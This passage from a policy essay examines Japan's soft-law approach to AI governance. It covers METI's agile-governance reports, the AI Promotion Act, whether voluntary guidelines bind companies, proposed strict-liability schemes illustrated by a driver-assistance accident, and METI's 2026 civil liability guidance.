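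His content analysis of the four reports can show what vision they offered and how it developed, but not what officials would have done without them. The borrowed definition and the repeated cycle are better evidence that the reports influenced the guidelines. The reports could at least plausibly have influenced the Act too, through ministry staff. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, which Ichikawa wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, observes that METI and MIC are the only parts of the government with expertise in AI technology. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates national AI strategy, depends on staff on loan, mostly from those two ministries.

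Japan already preferred soft law before the study group existed. Japan proposed principles for AI research to the G7 in 2016, and MIC published non-binding guidelines in 2017 and 2019. Ichikawa attributes this preference mainly to culture and institutions. The Japanese public worries less than Western publics about AI threatening humanity in the future, precautionary laws are hard to enact in Japan, and most businesses there follow official guidance even when it is not binding. Ichikawa adds that rigid laws make agile governance difficult, as the study group itself argues. The reports seem to have provided a theory that supported Japan's existing preference and then became one of the reasons for keeping it.

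METI's reports had been in circulation for years by 2024, but they did not prevent two proposals for new AI rules that year. In February, a team from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party outlined a bill that would have required companies to notify the government about advanced AI systems and report on them. In May, a white paper from the Cabinet Office's AI strategy team also recommended new rules for large foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many other products rely.

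A year later, a Cabinet Office committee chose existing laws and voluntary measures over the stricter plans in its interim report, as Hiroki Habuka describes in CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* (February 2025). To explain the change, Habuka points to Donald Trump's return to power in the United States, growing doubts in Europe about strict AI rules, the difficulty of assessing advanced models, and the ruling party's loss of its majority in October 2024. On this account, Japan moved with its allies, first towards regulation and then away from it.

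Foreign politics cannot be the whole explanation, because Prime Minister Fumio Kishida had already promised on 1 August 2024, three months before the American election, that any new law would be friendly to business and adaptable to changes in technology (Japan Up Close, 2024). The government also had economic motives. Sakamaki (2025), in *Japan's light-touch regulatory plans back 'most AI-friendly nation' ambitions*, linked the planned law to the competition for AI investment. According to the Cabinet Office's 2026 slides, Japan outside Tokyo has lost about a fifth of its working-age population in 30 years, and the government hopes that AI and robots will make up for missing workers. These concerns gave the government good reason to avoid a strict AI law, whatever METI's study group wrote.

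The reports also leave open how strict such a law should be. The study group accepted that the state might oblige companies to disclose information, and it favoured co-regulation, in which the law sets the framework and reporting duties while companies write and run the detailed rules. The ruling party's 2024 outline, with its compulsory reports, arguably fitted that model better than the Act that passed. Politics and economic policy therefore probably explain the Act's light approach better than agile governance does. Without METI's reports, Japan would most likely still have had voluntary guidelines and a mild law, but the guidelines would probably not have been organised around the two loops.

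Habuka was the 2021 report's lead author and now comments regularly on Japanese AI policy for CSIS. His CSIS paper *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* applies the study group's term "agile governance" to the Act and later reforms. He has first-hand knowledge, but his use of the term is not independent evidence that the reports shaped the law. His criticism carries more weight, because it goes against his interest in showing that the model has succeeded. In February 2025 he described the Cabinet Office committee's discussions as closed and lacking in transparency, and urged the government to include a wider range of people. The committee had therefore prepared the way for the Act without the open participation that the study group considered essential.

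## Can largely voluntary rules hold companies to account?

Neither Japan's AI guidelines nor its AI Promotion Act carries penalties. The World Economic Forum's *Global leadership, local action* (January 2026) warns that without legal mandates, companies may interpret the principles to suit themselves or ignore them, leaving gaps that reckless firms could exploit. It proposes standardised reporting, certification and incentives to comply.

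Supporters argue that the guidelines bind companies in practice. Kyoko Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, writes that Japanese companies tend to follow official guidance because they fear damaging their reputation, losing government support or facing stricter rules later. Leading companies also sit on the panels that write the guidelines, which implicitly commits them to the result. Lawyers at Baker McKenzie describe how state subsidies add stronger pressure. When farmers use them to buy smart farming equipment, their service contracts must follow the agriculture ministry's guidelines on AI and data, although no statute makes those guidelines compulsory.

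The subsidy example is convincing, but it applies only where the state is paying. Elsewhere much depends on reputation. In *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.4* (2025), METI's own study group recorded the view that bad publicity may not deter a company whose customers cannot see what it does, or one that does not care. The damage to a company's reputation also depends on how the press covers a scandal. A well-known bank has a lot to lose, but few people would recognise the supplier of the scoring model in its software.

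The group also heard that Japanese fines are too low to deter companies. For example, the maximum corporate fine for bribing foreign officials was 300 million yen until a 2023 amendment raised it to 1 billion. In the United States, the limit can be twice the gain or loss from the crime, and companies have paid the equivalent of tens of billions of yen.

Yoshinaga concedes that Japan's approach depends on trust, and that the government may need stronger rules if companies do not act responsibly. According to the law firm One Asia Lawyers Group (2026), the government promised in its July 2026 AI plan to constantly review the legal framework, including the AI Promotion Act. This makes the threat of stricter law a little more credible, but officials can only carry it out if they know which companies are complying.

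### Do companies comply in substance?

There is little good evidence on how companies use the AI guidelines. Yoshinaga writes that many technology companies already followed the earlier guidelines that the current ones build on, but gives no figures. The World Economic Forum's article cites Japan's AI Governance Association, which has more than 100 member companies and offers tools for rating their own AI governance. Membership shows interest, but neither it nor a self-rating proves that a company follows the guidelines.

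METI's 2018 survey on the Corporate Governance Code gives a reason for doubt. In it, 28% of companies admitted complying only formally, and the true share may well be higher because companies were reporting on themselves. The survey is old and covers corporate governance rather than the governance of AI, but it still weakens Yoshinaga's argument, because it shows that some companies responded to the pressure to comply by completing the paperwork without following the code in practice.

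The Digital Platform Transparency Act is a better test of co-regulation, because it backs voluntary improvements with a legal duty to report. Large platforms report to METI, which reviews their conduct and tells them what to improve. METI completed the first review in December 2022 and the fourth in December 2025. The reviews cover online marketplaces, app stores and two kinds of digital advertising (Ishikawa, Sakurada and colleagues, *Japanese policy and regulatory developments*, 2026). METI also draws on expert opinions, public consultation and complaints from businesses that use the platforms, so it does not have to rely solely on the platforms' own reports.

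In the fourth review, METI asked online marketplaces to describe their measures in more detail, widen their definition of a complaint, and check whether their search rankings work as designed and report the results. The rankings request is valuable because sellers cannot check rankings from outside. But METI was still asking for basic detail in the fourth year, and it found room for improvement in complaint handling across several sectors. Ishikawa and colleagues list METI's requests but do not report what the platforms changed after earlier ones. Their account shows that the process gives officials information and a reason to keep asking, but not that it changes what companies do.

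Japan's parliament went further for app stores in June 2024, when it passed a smartphone software law that bans specific conduct by Apple and Google, such as blocking rival app stores, with a penalty of 20% of the relevant sales. The law took full effect on 18 December 2025, the day after METI published its fourth review. The government justified the law by citing weak market pressure on the two companies and slow antitrust cases, not a failure of the Transparency Act. The Transparency Act also has a different aim, which is to make platforms' terms visible rather than to open markets to competitors. But it had covered both companies' app stores since 2021, and lawmakers evidently did not expect disclosure and dialogue to open the market.

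### Who writes the rules, and who gets a say?

Companies that help write a standard can write one they already meet. Yoshinaga counts companies' seats on government panels as a strength, but those seats also let them weaken the rules they will later follow. She replies that the panel for the AI guidelines also included academics, start-ups and civil-society organisations. In 2025 the study group proposed that independent expert bodies certify companies, but it left open who would pay those bodies.

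Citizens have less influence. Habuka had already criticised the Cabinet Office's AI committee as closed. The study group's February 2023 member list again includes nobody from a consumer organisation or trade union. Parliament also loses influence when a ministry's guideline or an industry standard settles what a broad legal goal such as "fairness" requires, because no elected body has voted on that meaning. This is why Murakami wanted legislatures and courts to act as a counterweight.

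The group answered these worries in 2025 with an argument about the rule of law, which it defines as consistent government by reasoned law rather than by a ruler's whim or by force. In Society 5.0, a company's software can shape people's lives as government orders do, so the group wants the rule of law to bind companies too. It therefore widens "law" to include standards, guidelines, algorithms and computer code. It also treats the agile cycle as a form of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because companies have to keep giving reasons for their systems and revise them with the people affected.

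Parliament cannot debate every change to a program, so the group would let a company decide at first whom to consult. Anyone unfairly left out should be able to demand a place in later decisions, and courts should provide a remedy for any harm. The group believes these later checks justify letting companies act quickly.

The group is right that companies with this much power should have to justify how they use it. Calling their code "law" is less convincing, because the code is what the law needs to control. Unlike a statute, a company's ranking algorithm isn't open for anyone to read, and elected representatives haven't voted on it. Traditionally, a person who breaks no published rule faces no penalty. The group would instead protect companies from unexpected penalties if they sincerely practise agile governance. A court's judgement of a company's sincerity is much harder to predict than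 its judgement of whether the company has broken a written rule.

The right to join later also has practical gaps. The group sets out no procedure or deadline, and people cannot object to a consultation they never heard about. The group heard that legal costs make some people give up, and it expected that judges would often lack the expertise to assess whether an automated government decision was correct. A right to be heard later could correct some mistakes, but it does not replace a vote in parliament.

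### Liability without fault

The study group proposes to address the lack of penalties with binding law on liability. It argued in METI's 2022 report that existing law punishes companies for breaching set duties, so the safest course is to comply formally and do nothing more. Under strict liability, formal compliance would no longer protect a company from paying for the harm it causes. The group outlined one liability scheme in 2022 and a different one in 2025.

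| | 2022 scheme | 2025 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Strict criminal liability for parties connected with an accident | Strict civil liability for companies that develop, supply or operate the system |
| Harm from a known risk | The company gives information and pays compensation | The company pays compensation, with insurance to cover it |
| Harm from an unforeseeable risk | Prosecutors defer charges if the company cooperates and promises improvements | The company is exempt if it proves that a proper search did not find the risk |
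| Who then pays the victim | A public fund | A private or public collective scheme |
| Company that conceals facts or refuses to cooperate | Heavy fines and loss of certification | Criminal penalties linked to deferred prosecution, presented as a view voiced in the group |

The case for strict civil liability is economic. Suppose a driver-assistance system causes harm worth 100 million yen a year, and a better warning system costing 30 million a year would halve it. A manufacturer that has to pay for all the harm will install the warning system, because its total cost falls from 100 million to 80 million yen. No judge or official has to work out whether the warning system is worthwhile.

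Under a negligence rule, a court has to decide that. If the manufacturer then installs the warning system, it pays nothing for the remaining 50 million yen of harm. The car's price doesn't include that harm, so the manufacturer sells more cars than it would if it had to pay.

Liability works only if victims know they have been harmed and are able to make a claim. Ishikawa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that METI's experts discussed in December 2025. A property company rejects a rental applicant after using an AI screening system, and the applicant suspects bias only after learning that a colleague with similar attributes passed. Without that discovery, the company would have faced no claim under any liability rule. Strict liability is therefore better suited to car accidents than to hidden discrimination.

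Strict liability can also bankrupt a small company or frighten a cautious one, and the group cites evidence that even Japan's listed companies avoid risk. The group therefore wants insurance with premiums based on each company's actual risk. An insurer could monitor live data from the system, much as some car insurers do with drivers. Insurers have no statistics on risks that nobody has identified, so the state might have to share the cost, as it does for earthquakes.

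In 2022 the group proposed a system similar to deferred prosecution agreements. Under these agreements, a company admits the offence, helps investigators, pays and reforms, and in return the prosecutor suspends the charge. If the company breaks the deal, its admission makes it easy to convict. By 2025 the group presented this only as a view expressed in its discussions, and noted strong support for keeping the present system as well.

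In the United States, the agreements depend on broad criminal laws, very large fines, rewards for whistleblowers, protection for confidential talks with lawyers, and published guidance for prosecutors. The group accepts that copying the agreements alone would not work. As evidence that the American agreements work, it cites figures from the law firm Gibson Dunn showing that total corporate fines have generally risen since 2003. But fines could also rise because companies commit more crimes or because prosecutors bring bigger cases.

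### A driver-assistance accident

The group's main example in 2025 is a machine that works alongside a person, such as a car that steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Occasionally the software does something unexpected, and the driver has to step in. The group cites research suggesting that people may pay less attention when a machine does the work. Even trained people struggle with very rare events, such as a dangerous item appearing in airport baggage.

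Japanese law can still hold the driver responsible. In 2020 the Yokohama District Court convicted a driver who had become very sleepy while using driver assistance shortly before a serious motorway accident. Some in the group argued that punishing drivers does not make the system safer. They also saw problems with adding rules for manufacturers, because nobody yet knows which interface would keep drivers alert.

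Suppose such a car fails to brake for a stopped van, the driver looks up too late, and a road worker dies. Under the 2022 scheme, the manufacturer and others connected with the accident would face strict criminal liability. The manufacturer could have foreseen that drivers would stop paying attention, so it would have to hand over its data and pay compensation.

The outcome would differ if the cause was unforeseeable, such as the car's camera reacting badly to a new kind of roadside display. The manufacturer would then have to help investigators and promise a fix, prosecutors would defer the charge, and a public fund would compensate the family. If the manufacturer hid its data, it would face heavy fines and could lose its certification.

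Under the 2025 scheme, the manufacturer would pay for the inattention accident even though no proven remedy exists, because the risk is known. In the roadside display case, the manufacturer would be exempt if it proved it had searched properly for risks, and the collective scheme would then pay the family. The group left open how the manufacturer, its software supplier and other parties would share the cost.

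The 2025 scheme is better for the family, who would not have to prove that anybody was at fault. It also better fits the group's aim of learning from accidents instead of looking for someone to blame. The 2022 scheme starts by exposing companies to criminal charges even for accidents they could not have foreseen.

### Who proves that a risk was unknowable?

Under the 2025 scheme, the company would have to prove that it looked for risks properly, for example by following a certification body's standards, and still did not find the risk in question. The group says that this differs from negligence, where a court judges how the company looked for risks, predicted their effects and prevented harm. Under the scheme, only the search for risks would matter, and the company would decide for itself how much to spend on prevention.

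But a court would still have to decide what counts as the same risk. The group does not say how specifically the court should describe it, though that could decide most cases. Every manufacturer knew that "the software may misread the road", so nobody would be exempt if the court described the risk that broadly. If the description were as narrow as "the camera may misread this display in evening light", almost every accident would count as unknowable.

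The standards for a proper search matter just as much. If companies dominate the bodies that write them, they can influence when they have to pay, so the objection that companies write their own rules applies to the liability law too. A company also has a reason not to search further than the standard requires. If it finds another risk that it cannot fix, it is liable for any resulting harm, but it would have been exempt had it not looked.

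The group recognised that a company might know about a problem and pretend that it did not. To guard against this, it proposed criminal liability with deferred prosecution, the part of the scheme it was least settled on. This measure would not help much against a company that chose not to look for problems.

### What METI adopted in 2026

In August 2025, a month before the report on strict liability came out, METI opened a separate study group on civil liability for AI. METI warned in its slides for the first meeting that companies might neglect AI governance while its link to liability remained unclear. But this group did not set out to change the law. According to the minutes, someone at the meeting commented that its purpose was to apply existing ideas of negligence and causation to AI.

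METI published the resulting *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) on 9 April, after about a month of public comment. The guidance keeps negligence as the general rule, creates no new rules and does not bind the courts. METI therefore did not adopt the strict liability or the collective compensation scheme that the study group had proposed.

The guidance gives the AI guidelines some legal weight. If a company analysed its risks in line with the guidelines and an unusual risk still caused harm, the analysis counts as evidence that the company could not have foreseen the harm. Reasonable precautions also count in its favour. Whether the company followed the guidelines does not decide the case by itself.

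This is good evidence that the guidelines matter in practice, and it resembles the 2025 exemption for companies that search properly. But the study group had combined that exemption with strict liability and a fund for victims. Under the 2026 guidance, careful companies get some protection, but victims relying on the general rule still have to prove negligence.

METI's experts came closest to agile governance when they discussed AI that replaces human judgement. They drew on two Supreme Court rulings about unauthorised withdrawals from cash machines, in which the court looked at how the bank had set up and managed the whole system. A company using such AI would similarly have to design a safe process and keep checking it, since an update, for example, could make the AI less accurate.

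If the AI only helps a person decide, the user is mainly responsible for the final decision. The developer is liable only in limited situations, such as when it failed to explain what the AI cannot do. The guidance cites a 2018 case in which a driver followed a navigation system onto an overgrown road and scratched the car. The Fukushima District Court rejected the claim because the driver should have judged whether the road was safe.

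If a court treated driver assistance in the same way, most of the responsibility would fall on the driver again, the result that members of the study group criticised in 2025. The road worker's family might instead use the Product Liability Act, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even without proof of negligence. The Act covers a car with faulty software, but not software on its own.

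The European Union has extended its product liability rules to software, and member states have until December 2026 to put the change into national law. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has studied what the European rules would mean for the Japanese Act. A similar change in Japan would bring the law closer to the study group's 2025 scheme than METI's guidance has, although victims would still have to prove that the software was defective.
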